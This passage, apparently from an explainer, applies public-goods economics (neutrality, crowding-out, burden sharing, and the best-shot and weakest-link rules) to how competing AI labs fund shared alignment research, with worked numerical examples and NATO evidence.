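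Buchholz and colleagues find that group members with identical preferences voluntarily contribute more in total when resources are more concentrated. This is one reason to favour fewer, larger labs, but the model leaves out most of the usual objections to concentration, such as higher prices.

The merger would still raise total funding, and the split would still lower it, if the labs were less generous than in the example. With the smaller weight on ln G, the total would rise from 5 to 8 after the merger and fall from 5 to 3 after the split, though an entrant with 70 would add nothing.

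Adding labs can also make an agreement easier to accept. Under a rule that every lab gives half of its resources, the smallest of the three labs does worse than by free riding. With two labs of each size, voluntary giving produces a total of 66.7, while the rule would produce 200. The smallest labs' payoff, x × G, would rise from 2,667 to 4,000, so they would accept the rule. Buchholz and colleagues prove that, with this payoff, three copies of any group are enough for every member to gain from such a rule, however unequal the members are. Each lab would still be tempted to break the agreement afterwards, and larger groups are still harder to organise, as Olson argued.

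### Start-ups, spin-outs and national champions

A start-up with new capital resembles the entrant with 70 only if its money is new to the industry. Investors who back it may put less into the existing labs. Each contributor keeps for itself an amount equal to total funding, so the start-up must bring more than 53.3 of new money for the total to rise. If more than 16.7 of its 70 would otherwise have gone to the two contributing labs, the total falls.

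A small start-up can still raise the total if it does research cheaply. In Cornes and Hartley's version of the model, where costs differ between labs, a lab with resources of 40 that does research at half the usual cost supplies as much research as an ordinary lab with 80. Its entry raises the total from 53.3 to 60, whereas an ordinary lab with 40 would add nothing.

When staff leave a lab to found another, the result is closer to a split. If a spin-out takes resources of 20 from the largest lab and raises no other money, it is too small to contribute, and total funding falls from 53.3 to 46.7. It would have to raise 53.3 of new capital to restore the original total. Founders who left because they cared more about safety might contribute even without new capital, but with resources of 20 they would have to put more than 2.3 times as much weight on ln G as the other labs do.

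A new national champion, a company that a government backs to compete with foreign leaders, could fit any of these cases. If the government gave it 200 in new money, the champion would contribute 100 to alignment and the other labs would stop contributing, so the total would rise by 46.7. If the government created it by merging the two largest labs, the total would be 80. If the government formed it from part of an existing contributor and added little new money, the total would fall, as it does with a spin-out.

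These figures also assume that the champion publishes its alignment research. A government might keep the results inside the country, in which case they would not count towards the total that all labs share. If the champion published nothing and took business worth 30 from the largest lab, total funding would fall from 53.3 to 43.3, even before counting any effect of racing on the labs' incentives.

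## Does it matter which lab has the money?

Money moves between existing labs when customers switch from one company's models to another's, or when an investor backs one lab instead of its rival. In the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model, if both labs already contribute to alignment research and neither loses more than it was giving, the shift does not change total alignment funding, even when one lab spends much more on alignment than the other.

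### The neutrality theorem

Suppose that 10 units of resources move from the largest lab to the middle lab in the running example, so that they have 90 and 70 instead of 100 and 60. The largest lab cuts its gift from 46.7 to 36.7, and the middle lab raises its gift from 6.7 to 16.7. Total funding stays at 53.3, and both labs still keep 53.3 for their own uses, so no lab's payoff changes, including the smallest lab's.

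Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved the general result that moving income from one contributor to another doesn't change the total they give, even if some give away more of each extra dollar than others do. Economists had assumed that such differences would change the total. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the result in 1986, and economists now call it neutrality.

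The theorem requires that every lab that gains or loses money already contributes, and that no lab loses more than it contributes. The largest lab could therefore lose up to 46.7 to the middle lab without affecting total funding, but the middle lab could lose only 6.7 to the largest. The theorem also relies on the model's assumptions that a unit of research costs every lab the same and that labs care about total funding but not who provides it.

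### Why the total stays the same

How much a contributor keeps for itself depends only on total funding, G. In the running example it keeps exactly G. With other payoffs it might keep half of G or three times G, but a larger total always goes with keeping more. Each contributor's resources equal what it keeps plus what it gives. Adding this up over all the contributors gives

combined resources = everything they keep + G.

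For the two contributors in the example, this is 160 = 2G + G. Moving money between them doesn't change the 160. The right-hand side rises with G, so only one value of G satisfies the equation, and that value is still 53.3. Since G is the same, each lab keeps the same amount as before, and its gift rises or falls by exactly what it gained or lost.

The middle lab is content with this because it faces the same choice as before. It used to have 60 of its own and 46.7 from the largest lab, or 106.7 altogether. Now it has 70 of its own and 36.7 from the largest lab, which is again 106.7, so it picks the same total.

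The proof doesn't require the labs to have the same preferences. Suppose the middle lab cares twice as much about alignment, so that its payoff is ln x + 2 ln G. It then keeps only G/2 for itself, the equation becomes 160 = 1.5G + G, and total funding is 64. The largest lab gives 36 and the middle lab 28.

Moving 10 from the largest lab to the middle lab leaves the total at 64. If the other lab's gift stayed fixed, the middle lab would give two thirds of any extra money and the largest lab only half, so the transfer at first raises the total by about 1.7. The largest lab then cuts its gift again because the middle lab is giving more, and the middle lab adds more because the largest is giving less. The largest ends up giving 26 and the middle lab 38.

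So an investor who wants more alignment research and is choosing between two labs that both fund it gains nothing by picking the more safety-minded one. In the original example, 10 of new money would raise total funding by 3.3 whichever contributor received it. Faias and colleagues point out a stranger implication, that contributors don't care which of them receives extra income. The middle lab would be as pleased to see 10 go to its largest rival as to receive the money itself. It is hard to imagine a real lab feeling this way about a competitor.

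### Larger transfers, and transfers to free riders

| | Labs' resources | Their gifts, in the same order | Total funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100, 60, 40 | 46.7, 6.7, 0 | 53.3 |
| 10 from largest to middle | 90, 70, 40 | 36.7, 16.7, 0 | 53.3 |
| 8 from middle to largest | 108, 52, 40 | 54, 0, 0 | 54 |
| 10 from largest to smallest | 90, 60, 50 | 40, 10, 0 | 50 |
| All three equal | 66.7 each | 16.7 each | 50 |

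If the middle lab loses 8 to the largest, it can't offset the whole loss by giving less, because it was giving only 6.7. It stops contributing, and the remaining 1.3 comes out of its own uses. The largest lab is now the only contributor and gives half of its 108, so the total rises to 54. Every further unit moved in this direction would add another half unit. (A merger of the two labs also changes the number of contributors, so the theorem doesn't cover it.)

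Making the three labs equal has the opposite effect and lowers total alignment funding to 50. All of the fall comes from the first 10 that the smallest lab receives, because a free rider spends extra money on itself while the lab that lost the money gives less. Once the labs have 90, 60 and 50, the smallest is on the verge of contributing, and further levelling doesn't change the total. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* lists this among the 1986 paper's surprises, since one might expect a more equal group to share the work better.

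Equality can also leave the labs worse off as a group. If x × G again stands for expected profit, three equal labs earn 2,500 each, or 7,500 in total. With resources of 108, 52 and 40, they earn 2,916, 2,808 and 2,160, or 7,884 in total, although the smallest lab would prefer equality. *In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) proved that overall welfare can rise if incomes become unequal enough that only the rich contribute.

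In a larger group, even the parties that lose money can be better off. Buchholz and Rübbelke (2020), in *Improving Public Good Supply and Income Equality*, describe a case with 16 parties that also works with the payoff used here, x × G. If 16 labs have 100 each, total funding is 94. If one lab has 640 and the others have 64 each, the richest lab gives 320 and the others give nothing. The smaller labs each have over a third less money than before, but their payoff rises from 8,858 to 20,480.

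Free riders might therefore want to give money to a contributor. Suppose one lab has 100 and three others have 40 each. The large lab contributes 50 to alignment research and the others contribute nothing. If each small lab transfers 1 to the large lab, the large lab has 103 and contributes 51.5, and each small lab's payoff rises from 2,000 to about 2,009. But if only one small lab did this, its payoff would fall to 1,970, so the three would need an agreement. Cornes and Hartley derive the general condition for free riders to gain from such transfers, which is easier to meet when there are more free riders to share the cost and when contributors give a larger part of any extra money.

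### When one lab does research more cheaply

Neutrality made some economists suspicious of the model itself. In *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, Bernheim (1986) argued that assuming people care about their own gifts only because of what they add to the total has "untenable implications". Real contributors might differ from those in the theorem in several ways, and differences in research costs are probably the easiest to see.

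Suppose the middle lab can produce a unit of alignment research at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1. With the original resources, the labs produce 58.3 units in total. If 10 then moves from the largest lab to the middle lab, the total rises to 59.2, because money that bought 10 units of research at the largest lab buys 12.5 at the middle one. Both labs then adjust their gifts, which removes most of the extra 2.5 units.

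Losing the money raises the largest lab's payoff from 3,403 to 3,501, and the other two labs gain as well. Cornes and Hartley prove that every lab gains whenever money moves from a contributor with higher costs to one with lower costs, as long as both keep contributing.

Buchholz and Konrad (1995), in *Strategic Transfers and Private Provision of Public-Goods*, found that the less productive of two contributors has reason to make large, unconditional gifts to the more productive one. In the example, the largest lab would do best to hand over about 38 and stop doing alignment research itself, which would bring total research to 61.5 units.

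A lab can be worse off for being better at research. When the middle and largest labs have the same costs, the middle lab's payoff is 2,844. If the middle lab's costs fall by a fifth, its payoff drops to 2,722, because the largest lab responds by doing less research and leaving more of it to the middle lab. A lab that expected this might not try hard to make its open research cheaper, unless the same improvements also helped its products.

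### When giving brings a private benefit

Selective incentives, such as a good reputation among recruits, can also give a lab a reason to fund alignment research itself, as can the things its staff learn that never appear in its papers. The economist James Andreoni used the term impure altruism for giving by people who care about the total amount given and also benefit from their own gift. For charitable donors, that benefit is often a pleasant feeling, which economists call a warm glow.

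A lab with both motives no longer treats a rival's gift as a perfect substitute for its own. Suppose each lab's payoff is ln x + ln G + 0.1 ln g, where g is its own gift. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) uses the same form with different weights to illustrate the idea. All three labs now contribute, giving 43.4, 14.8 and 6.8, for a total of 65.0.

If 10 units move from the largest lab to the middle lab, the largest cuts its gift by only 7.6, because with a deeper cut it would lose too much of the private benefit of giving. The middle lab raises its gift by 6.2, so total funding falls to 63.8. According to Faias and colleagues, Andreoni showed that a transfer raises the total only if the receiving lab is the more altruistic of the two, meaning that it cares more about the total, relative to its own gift, than the other lab does. In this example the more altruistic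 lab is the largest one, because the private benefit of one more unit is small for a lab that already gives a lot.

So the investor's choice between two contributing labs may matter after all. But the lab that publicises its safety work most may be a poor choice if publicity is its main reason for doing the work.

### Prices, hidden resources and partly shared research

Price changes are less of a problem for the theorem than they might seem, because a neutral transfer doesn't raise the price of what the newly richer lab buys. After the transfer, each contributor buys exactly what it bought before for its own uses, and the labs together fund the same amount of research. As Warr points out, prices stay the same because demand does.

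When a free rider gains or loses money, its purchases change. Suppose money moves from a small lab that spends everything on chips to a lab that also hires alignment researchers. Chips may get cheaper and researchers more expensive, which changes what every other lab can afford and how much it wants to give. Faias and colleagues report that, with these price effects, a transfer from a free rider to a contributor can raise or lower total funding.

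Large contributors may also realise that their own decisions affect prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality then fails, even if all the contributors are identical. With AI labs, this might happen through the market for computing power. A lab that rents out spare chips gains when the price rises, while a lab that rents them from others loses. Moving chips from one lab to the other changes how much each gains or loses from a price change, and so how much each wants to spend on alignment rather than computing power.

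A lab also can't offset a change it doesn't know about. In the earlier case where the middle lab cares twice as much about alignment, suppose 10 moves from the largest lab to the middle lab, and each notices only the change in its own resources. The largest lab cuts its gift by 5 and the middle lab adds 6.7, so the total stays 1.7 higher until they find out.

*Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* analyses the case where contributors know only the likely range of one another's resources. In that case, taxing everyone at the same percentage and paying back the expected revenue in fixed sums can raise or lower total contributions, even if the same people contribute. This happens because the tax takes more from those who turn out to be richer, and the others can't see exactly how much to adjust.

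Labs also fund several kinds of alignment research. One lab might pay only for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), another only for safety tests. Warr noted that his neutrality proof doesn't extend directly to two or more public goods. Later work that Faias and colleagues review shows that neutrality still holds if some contributor funds both goods. If money moves from the interpretability lab to the testing lab, a third lab that funds both can shift some of its spending from testing to interpretability and restore both totals. Without such a lab, the transfer would reduce interpretability research and increase testing.

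Neutrality is also less likely if published research is more useful to some labs than to others. Allouch studies networks in which each party benefits only from its direct neighbours' contributions, and finds that neutrality holds only for a special pattern of links around the contributors. Neutrality could fail in a similar way if a training method worked well only on models built like those of the lab that published it.

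### What happens in experiments

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem directly. Volunteers gave money to a shared fund, and the experimenters then unexpectedly moved income between members of the same group. This made some groups more equal and others less equal, but neither change affected total giving. But individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts, and poorer members gave more than predicted, by a wider margin than richer ones. The total seems to have held steady because these deviations roughly cancelled out, so it supports the theorem less strongly than it first appears to.

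A closely related prediction, which economists call complete crowding-out, has had more attention. If a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the public good they already fund, each contributor should cut its voluntary gift by exactly the amount of its tax. Taxing the two contributing labs 5 each and spending the 10 on open alignment research would therefore leave total funding at 53.3.

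Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tried this with 108 economics students. They played 20 rounds for cash in groups of three, changing groups after every four rounds. In each round, each student had seven tokens to keep or put into a group investment, and a table showed how much money each combination of choices would earn. In the only equilibrium, every student put in three tokens, although all of them would have earned most by putting in six each.

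For some of the students, Andreoni automatically put two of the seven tokens into the investment, as a tax would. The equilibrium was still three tokens each, so these students should have added just one. Students without the tax put in 2.78 tokens on average, and those with it put in 3.35, including the two compulsory ones. The two-token tax raised the total by only 0.57 per student, so 71.5 per cent of it was crowded out. In the last round with each group, when students could no longer influence what the same partners did next, 84 per cent was crowded out.

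Part of the difference could be because taxed students couldn't put in fewer than two tokens. But they also chose four or more tokens more often than untaxed students, in 39 per cent of decisions compared with 26 per cent. Andreoni checked whether the layout of the tables could explain the result and found it couldn't. He thought students might enjoy giving, or might give more freely when they knew the others had to pay something too.

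Studies of real charities find much less crowding-out than this (between 5 and 28 per cent in those Andreoni cites), though charities have features that laboratory experiments leave out, such as social pressure to give. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues found much more crowding-out. They paired each participant with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire, and let participants pay for books for the child through the American Red Cross. The experimenters were the only other source of money for the books, so they could control how much came from elsewhere.

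Crowding-out was 97 per cent when the experimenters gave little and 82 per cent when they gave a lot. The impure altruism model predicts this pattern, since a donor who sees a need largely met has little reason left to give except the warm glow. But Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated that on average the warm glow had less than a twentieth of the weight of concern for the child.

The laboratory experiments suggest that people offset most of a change in others' giving but seldom all of it. None of them involved companies. An AI lab's managers may respond more carefully than students do because the sums are much larger, but they may also have stronger private reasons to keep a safety team going whatever their rivals do.

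### How close AI labs come to neutrality

Labs are probably most likely to break the limit on how much a contributor can lose. This limit looks generous in the running example because the labs there give away so much. Suppose instead that the weight on ln G is 1/19, so that a lone lab would give 5 per cent of its resources, and that there are two labs with resources of 80 and one with 40. The two larger labs each give about 2. If one of them loses more than about 2 to the other, which is less than 3 per cent of its resources, it stops contributing. If it loses 10, total funding rises from 4.1 to 4.5, and only the richer lab contributes.

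A popular new model or a large investment could easily change a lab's resources by more than 3 per cent. For labs that spend little on open alignment research, the theorem therefore applies mainly to small changes. After a larger change, the outcome depends on whether the money went to the lab that keeps contributing or to one that free rides.

The labs' responses are also likely to be slower and less exact than the theorem requires. A lab that loses revenue can't immediately shrink its research team to the right size, and its rivals can see its papers much more easily than its budget. Differences in research skill and in the private value of safety work cause further departures from neutrality, in directions that depend on which lab gains. The theorem is most plausible for two labs that have similar research costs, both give substantial amounts, and watch each other's work closely. If a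 modest amount of money moves between them, total alignment funding should change much less than either lab's own spending.

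## Why does the largest lab pay most of the bill?

The neutrality theorem determines the labs' total funding, but not how they split it. In the running example, the largest lab has half of the combined resources and pays 87.5 per cent of the total, or 46.7 out of 53.3. The middle lab has 30 per cent of the resources and pays the other 12.5 per cent. The smallest has 20 per cent and pays nothing.

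Olson predicted a lopsided split of the bill using an example in which labs had no budgets. Adding budgets gives an exact rule for how much each lab pays.

### The contribution threshold

If all the labs have the same preferences, every contributor keeps the same amount for itself. Call this amount w*. A lab with more than w* gives away everything above it:

g = w − w*.

A lab whose money is at or below the contribution threshold, w*, gives nothing, because even if it spends everything on itself, it has no more than each contributor keeps. In the running example, each contributor keeps exactly G, so the threshold is 53.3.

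Larger labs therefore give a larger share of their resources as well as a larger amount. A lab at the threshold gives nothing, a lab with twice the threshold gives half of its resources, and a lab with four times the threshold gives three quarters.

(The rule compares labs within one equilibrium. If the largest lab received 10 of new money, it would not give all 10, because total funding and the threshold would both rise to 56.7. It would give 6.7 more.)

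Giving in proportion to size can't be an equilibrium here. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why for countries that share a defence, and the same reasoning applies to the labs. Suppose the three labs funded the same total of 53.3 but each gave the same fraction of its resources, so that their gifts were 26.7, 16 and 10.7. One more unit of research would then be worth 1.38 to the largest lab, 0.83 to the middle lab and 0.55 to the smallest. The unit costs each lab 1, so the largest would want to give more and the other two less.

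Labs with different preferences don't share a single threshold. *Identifying the free riders* (Andreoni and McGuire, 1993) gives a quick way to find which of them contribute. The method first calculates how much the others would have to give for each lab to stop giving. With the payoff used here, that figure equals the lab's own resources, which are 100, 60 and 40. The method then goes from the highest figure to the lowest, adding a lab if those already counted would fund less than its figure. The largest lab alone would fund 50, which is less than 60, so the middle lab also contributes. Together they would fund 53.3, which is more than 40, so the smallest lab gives nothing.

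### Why contributors end up equally well off

The largest lab starts with 40 more than the middle lab and spends all of the extra 40 on research that both can use. Each ends up with 53.3 for its own uses and 53.3 of shared research, so their payoffs are the same. Faias and colleagues prove that contributors with the same preferences always get equal payoffs, and that any lab below the threshold does worse than the contributors.

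In this model, a lab that free rides still ends up with less than the labs that pay. The smallest lab free rides because it is poor, and giving would leave it worse off. The smaller labs do get most of the gain from being in a group. If each lab were on its own and split its resources equally between x and G, its payoff, x × G, would be 2,500 for the largest, 900 for the middle and 400 for the smallest. In the group, the payoffs are 2,844, 2,844 and 2,133. The largest lab gains 14 per cent, while the middle lab's payoff more than triples and the smallest lab's rises more than fivefold.

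The equal outcome would look odd in a real industry, because a lab with far more money than its rival would have no more left to spend on products. It occurs only if the labs are very generous. If the weight on ln G is only 1/19, the threshold is 95, and the three labs keep 95, 60 and 40 for themselves.

### Does giving die out as the group grows?

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that as a population grows, the fraction of its members who give shrinks towards zero, and only the richest still give. New contributors raise total funding, which raises the threshold, and members whose resources fall below it stop giving. The threshold keeps rising until it is close to the resources of the very richest.

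To see how fast this happens, suppose the labs' resources are evenly spaced and the richest lab has 100. Ten labs would then have 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10.

| Number of labs | Total funding | Labs that give | Fraction that give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.0 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 87.3 | 13 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 44 | 4.4% |

The number of contributors still rises in this example, only much more slowly than the number of labs.

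Ten labs are far from the limit that Andreoni's theorem describes, so the theorem alone doesn't imply that only one of them will pay. If all ten had equal resources, all ten would give. In the evenly spaced group of ten, four labs give 32, 22, 12 and 2. The richest has 18 per cent of the group's resources and pays 47 per cent of the total, while the other three together pay slightly more than half.

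Even in a small group, low generosity can leave only the richest member contributing, as happens in large groups. With a weight of 1/19 on ln G, the richest of the ten evenly spaced labs gives 5 and the other nine give nothing. A second lab would contribute only if it were nearly as rich, with more than 95. For AI labs, the gap between the richest and second-richest lab and how much the labs care about safety therefore matter much more than whether there are seven labs or ten.

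The fraction of labs that contribute is also a poor guide to how well labs fund research. If thirty start-ups with resources of 5 each joined the three labs in the running example, that fraction would fall from two in three to two in thirty-three, but total funding wouldn't change.

Andreoni counted the result against the model. He later gave National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as examples of organizations whose funding the model is unlikely to describe, and concluded that people must have other reasons to give, such as the warm glow. For labs, the equivalent would be reputation or the skills their staff gain. In the earlier example with a small private benefit from giving, all three labs contributed, and the largest paid 67 per cent of the total instead of 87.5 per cent. If small labs publish a fair amount of alignment research, that would suggest private motives of this kind.

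### Three ways to be large

So far "largest" has meant richest, but Olson and Zeckhauser use it for the member that puts the highest absolute value on the shared good. A lab might value alignment research most because it has more resources, a larger stake in safer AI, or managers who care more about safety. A lab can have one of these without the others. Google can pay for research out of its advertising business, while Anthropic sells little besides its models and might lose a larger part of its value if a disaster shut the industry down.

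Stakes are easiest to study without income effects. Suppose G units of alignment research are worth 20√G in money to the three labs together, and the labs have stakes of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and pay in money. One more unit of research is worth 5/√G to the largest lab, which equals the unit's cost of 1 when G is 25. The same calculation gives 9 for the middle lab and 4 for the smallest.

| | Stake | Would fund alone | Gives in the group | Benefit | Net gain |
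|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Middle | 30% | 9 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Smallest | 20% | 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If each lab funded what it would have funded alone, the total would be 38, and each lab would find its last unit not worth the cost, so all three would cut back. The largest would stop cutting when the total fell to 25, but at that total the other two would still not want to fund anything. Olson and Zeckhauser describe the same process with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, in which the big one ends up paying for all of the defence.

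As in Olson's example, the largest lab pays the entire cost, and the middle lab ends up better off than the largest. Even a tiny lead in stakes has this effect. With stakes of 35, 33 and 32 per cent, the first lab would pay 12.25 and the others nothing. That seems implausible for real companies, which could hardly know their stakes to within two percentage points. When stakes are this close, budgets and private motives probably determine who pays.

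Suppose the labs agreed to fund the efficient total of 100 and split the cost in proportion to their stakes. The largest lab's net gain would double to 50, but the middle lab would still net 30 and the smallest 20, the same as they get by free riding, so they would have no reason to sign. The largest could threaten to stop paying. If it did, and the middle lab gave the 9 it would give alone, the largest would net 30, more than the 25 it gets by paying. The middle lab's net gain would drop from 30 to 9 and the smallest lab's from 20 to 12. But the others might not believe the threat. With total funding at 9, one more unit would be worth 1.67 to the largest lab and cost it only 1, so it would be tempted to start paying again. Olson and Zeckhauser also doubt that a large member gains much from hard bargaining, because a small partner can add little even if it gives in. This objection is weaker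 here, since the middle lab would pay 30 under the agreement.

Stronger concern for safety works differently, because a lab that has it gives more than its own profit would justify. Suppose the smallest lab in the running example puts twice as much weight on ln G as the others do. McGuire and Shrestha explain that each set of preferences then has its own threshold, which here is 57.1 for the two larger labs and 28.6 for the smallest. From largest to smallest, the labs give 42.9, 2.9 and 11.4, so the smallest gives four times as much as the middle one.

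If x × G stands for expected profit, the smallest lab's profit falls from 2,133 to 1,633 when it cares more than its rivals, while the profit of each of the other two rises from 2,844 to 3,265. A lab that cares more than its rivals in effect subsidizes them, which may be hard to keep up if it answers to investors.

An outsider who sees one lab paying for most of the open research can't easily tell why it does. The reason matters because a rich lab will give less after a bad year, a lab with a large stake will give less if its customers leave, and a lab that gives out of concern may give less when its leadership changes.

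### What happened in NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser wanted to explain why the United States bore so much of the cost of NATO, the Western military alliance. They thought national interest was enough to explain it, because each ally benefited from the others' forces and the biggest had the most to protect. They saw no need to appeal to American moral superiority, as some people did. If they were right, larger members should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence.

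Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national income in 1964 and by the share of that income spent on defence. The United States ranked first on both lists, spending 9 per cent on defence, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.49. A separate data set for 1960 gave 0.635. The pattern remained when Olson and Zeckhauser held income per person constant, so it did not arise because larger members were also richer per person.

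With only fourteen countries in the sample, Portugal had a big effect on the 1964 correlation, which would have been about 0.73 without it. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent of its income on defence, more than any other country except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Portugal was using troops against the independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. That spending was a private good for Portugal, so the theory does not predict that its defence budget would be as small as a free rider's.

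The best evidence in the paper comes from NATO's pipelines and supply depots. The allies had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay, so no country paid the full price of an extra unit. The theory predicts that the burden on large members should then shrink, and it did. The correlation between national income and the share of income spent on these facilities was −0.538, so smaller members paid proportionally more. American generosity can't easily explain why the same countries behaved so differently. But the test isn't clean, because the facilities were all in continental Europe and brought money to the countries that hosted them.

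Researchers have rarely found the pattern in the main defence budgets for the years after 1967, according to Kim and Sandler's *NATO at 70* (2020). Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* found almost no sign that rich allies paid a disproportionate share between 1999 and 2009, but some in 2010. Kim and Sandler found clear evidence of this for 2011 to 2017.

The usual explanation is that defence changed from a nearly pure public good into a mixture of public and private benefits. In the early 1960s NATO relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which protected every ally. In 1967 it adopted a strategy that gave a larger role to conventional forces. A tank division on one border does less to protect an ally at the other end of Europe, and a country can also use it for its own purposes, so small members had more reason to pay for their own forces. Kim and Sandler think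 Russian nationalism, terrorism and conflicts within states made defence more of a public good again after 2010.

Outside NATO, the evidence is even weaker. Alley studied 204 alliances between 1919 and 2007 and found little sign of free riding, according to *Net spills among NATO allies*. The Statecraft Lab (2021), where Alley works, suggests that alliance security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that allies bargain over who pays. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* calls the evidence on size and defence spending mixed at best.

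Even where researchers find the correlation, it may not show free riding. *Free-riding in alliances* argues that larger countries have wider military interests and would spend a larger share of their income on defence anyway. In 1964, for example, the United States had commitments in Asia that Luxembourg did not have. A comparison of labs would have the same problem. A large lab with many products has more models to test and more to learn from testing them, so it might do more alignment research than a small one even if nobody could free ride.

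The alliance studies give the most support to the prediction that the largest lab will pay most of the bill when the research helps all labs equally, like a general testing tool, and the least when the work mainly protects a lab's own products. The prediction may also fail in an emergency. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces joined in growing numbers, and Olson and Zeckhauser's explanation is that in an all-out war a country may put everything it saves back into defence. Labs that thought a disaster was close might do the same, and so not cut their own research because a rival was doing more.

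### When the main contributor stops

A group that depends on one large contributor is exposed to whatever happens to that contributor. If the largest lab in the running example loses 30 and the money leaves the industry instead of going to the middle lab, total funding falls by 10, to 43.3. Funding falls by less than the full loss because each of the two contributors also keeps 10 less for itself.

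Total funding can fall as much when the largest lab loses interest in alignment as when it loses money. If the largest lab keeps its resources but comes to care half as much about alignment, it cuts its gift from 46.7 to 20. The middle lab raises its gift from 6.7 to 20, and the total falls to 40.

If the largest lab stops giving, the middle lab raises its contribution from 6.7 to 26.7 and the smallest lab, which had given nothing, starts giving 6.7. The table compares this with three other cases. One has three equal labs with the same combined resources, another has the smaller weight on ln G, and the last uses the stakes of 50, 30 and 20 per cent without income effects.

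| | Total before | Just after one lab stops | After the others adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources of 100, 60 and 40 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Three equal labs | 50.0 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| 100, 60 and 40, smaller weight | 5.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Stakes of 50, 30 and 20 per cent | 25.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

(In the unequal cases, the lab that stops is the largest.)

The unequal group funds slightly more than the equal one as long as its largest lab keeps paying, but it loses 38 per cent of its funding when that lab stops, compared with 11 per cent for the equal group. In the stakes case the loss is 64 per cent. Funding in that case also falls if the largest lab loses only part of its stake, because funding depends on the square of the largest stake. If customers moved from the largest lab to the middle one until the stakes were 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the total would fall from 25 to 16, even though the research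 would be worth as much to the labs combined as before.

The model assumes that labs move straight from the first column of the table to the last, but real labs would spend some time in the middle one. The middle lab would have to quadruple its open alignment research to reach its new level, and the smallest would have to build a team from nothing. They might do this faster if they hired researchers leaving the largest lab. Until both reach their new levels, total funding could be as low as an eighth of what it was.

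## What if safety depends on the best result or on the weakest lab?

So far the labs' gifts have added up, so a unit from one lab could replace a unit from another. Economists call this the summation rule. Jack Hirshleifer introduced two alternatives in 1983 and corrected his diagram of one of them in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985). Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine and everyone uses the best one. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts. If each landowner along a coast builds one section of a sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest section, however high the others are.

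In the running example, let Q be the contribution that determines safety. A lab's payoff is then ln x + ln Q, and the figures below are again values of x × Q. On its own, each lab would give half of its resources, or 50, 30 and 20.

### When only the largest effort counts

In the best-shot case, a lab gains nothing from contributing less than another lab, so only one lab gives in equilibrium. If the largest lab gives 50, for example, the other two have no reason to give, because they would have to give more than 50 to change anything.

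The middle lab could also be the one that pays. If it gives 30, the largest lab gets 50 × 50, or 2,500, by funding 50 itself, but 100 × 30, or 3,000, by keeping all its money and relying on the middle lab's 30.

| Who pays | Effort that counts | Largest lab's payoff | Middle lab's payoff | Smallest lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lab | 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Middle lab | 30 | 3,000 | 900 | 1,200 |

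The smallest lab can't end up as the only funder, because the largest would rather give 50 than rely on the smallest lab's 20. With this payoff, a lab relies on another's work only if the other gives at least a quarter of what the first lab has. The funder gives half of its own resources, so it must have at least half as much as the richest lab.

The labs can therefore settle on the wrong payer. When the middle lab pays, the labs' combined payoff is 5,100 instead of 7,500, but the largest lab prefers this outcome and has no reason to step in. The labs can also misjudge each other. If both larger labs pay, the middle lab wastes its 30, and if each waits for the other, nobody does the work.

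If the labs could pool their money, they would do best to spend 100 at a single lab, the same amount that is efficient under summation. Voluntary funding reaches 50 or 30 per cent of that amount, compared with 53 per cent under summation.

A new lab also helps less, because only the largest contribution counts. A new lab with resources of 70 gives nothing if the largest lab is already paying, and its entry creates a third possible outcome, in which it pays 35 and the rest rely on it. Only a new lab with resources above 100 could raise the best outcome above 50.

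### When the smallest effort counts

Under weakest-link, no lab can free ride, because Q is zero if any lab gives nothing. Giving more than the lowest contributor doesn't help either. Each lab therefore matches the others up to the most it would ever want to give, and any common level from zero to 20 is an equilibrium. If all three labs give 12, a lab that goes up to 13 wastes a unit, and a lab that drops to 11 lowers Q for all three.

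All three labs prefer 20 to any lower level. At 20 their payoffs are 1,600, 800 and 400, while at 10 they are 900, 500 and 300. Hirshleifer took the top of the range as the equilibrium, which is reasonable if the labs can coordinate. Coordination may be harder when they don't know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, show that several equilibria then exist even if the parties look alike beforehand, and that even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

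At the top of the range, the labs reach 60 per cent of the efficient level, which is closer than they come under the other two rules. The efficient level is 33.3 because each unit of Q costs three units of money, one from each lab. Three equal labs with the same combined resources would each be willing to give 33.3, so they could reach the efficient level.

When labs have unequal resources, the poorest lab sets the ceiling on what each lab contributes. The two larger labs would gain if everyone gave 25, but the smallest lab's payoff would fall from 400 to 375. Hirshleifer compares the range between two parties' ceilings to a bargaining problem, because within that range one party can gain only at the other's expense.

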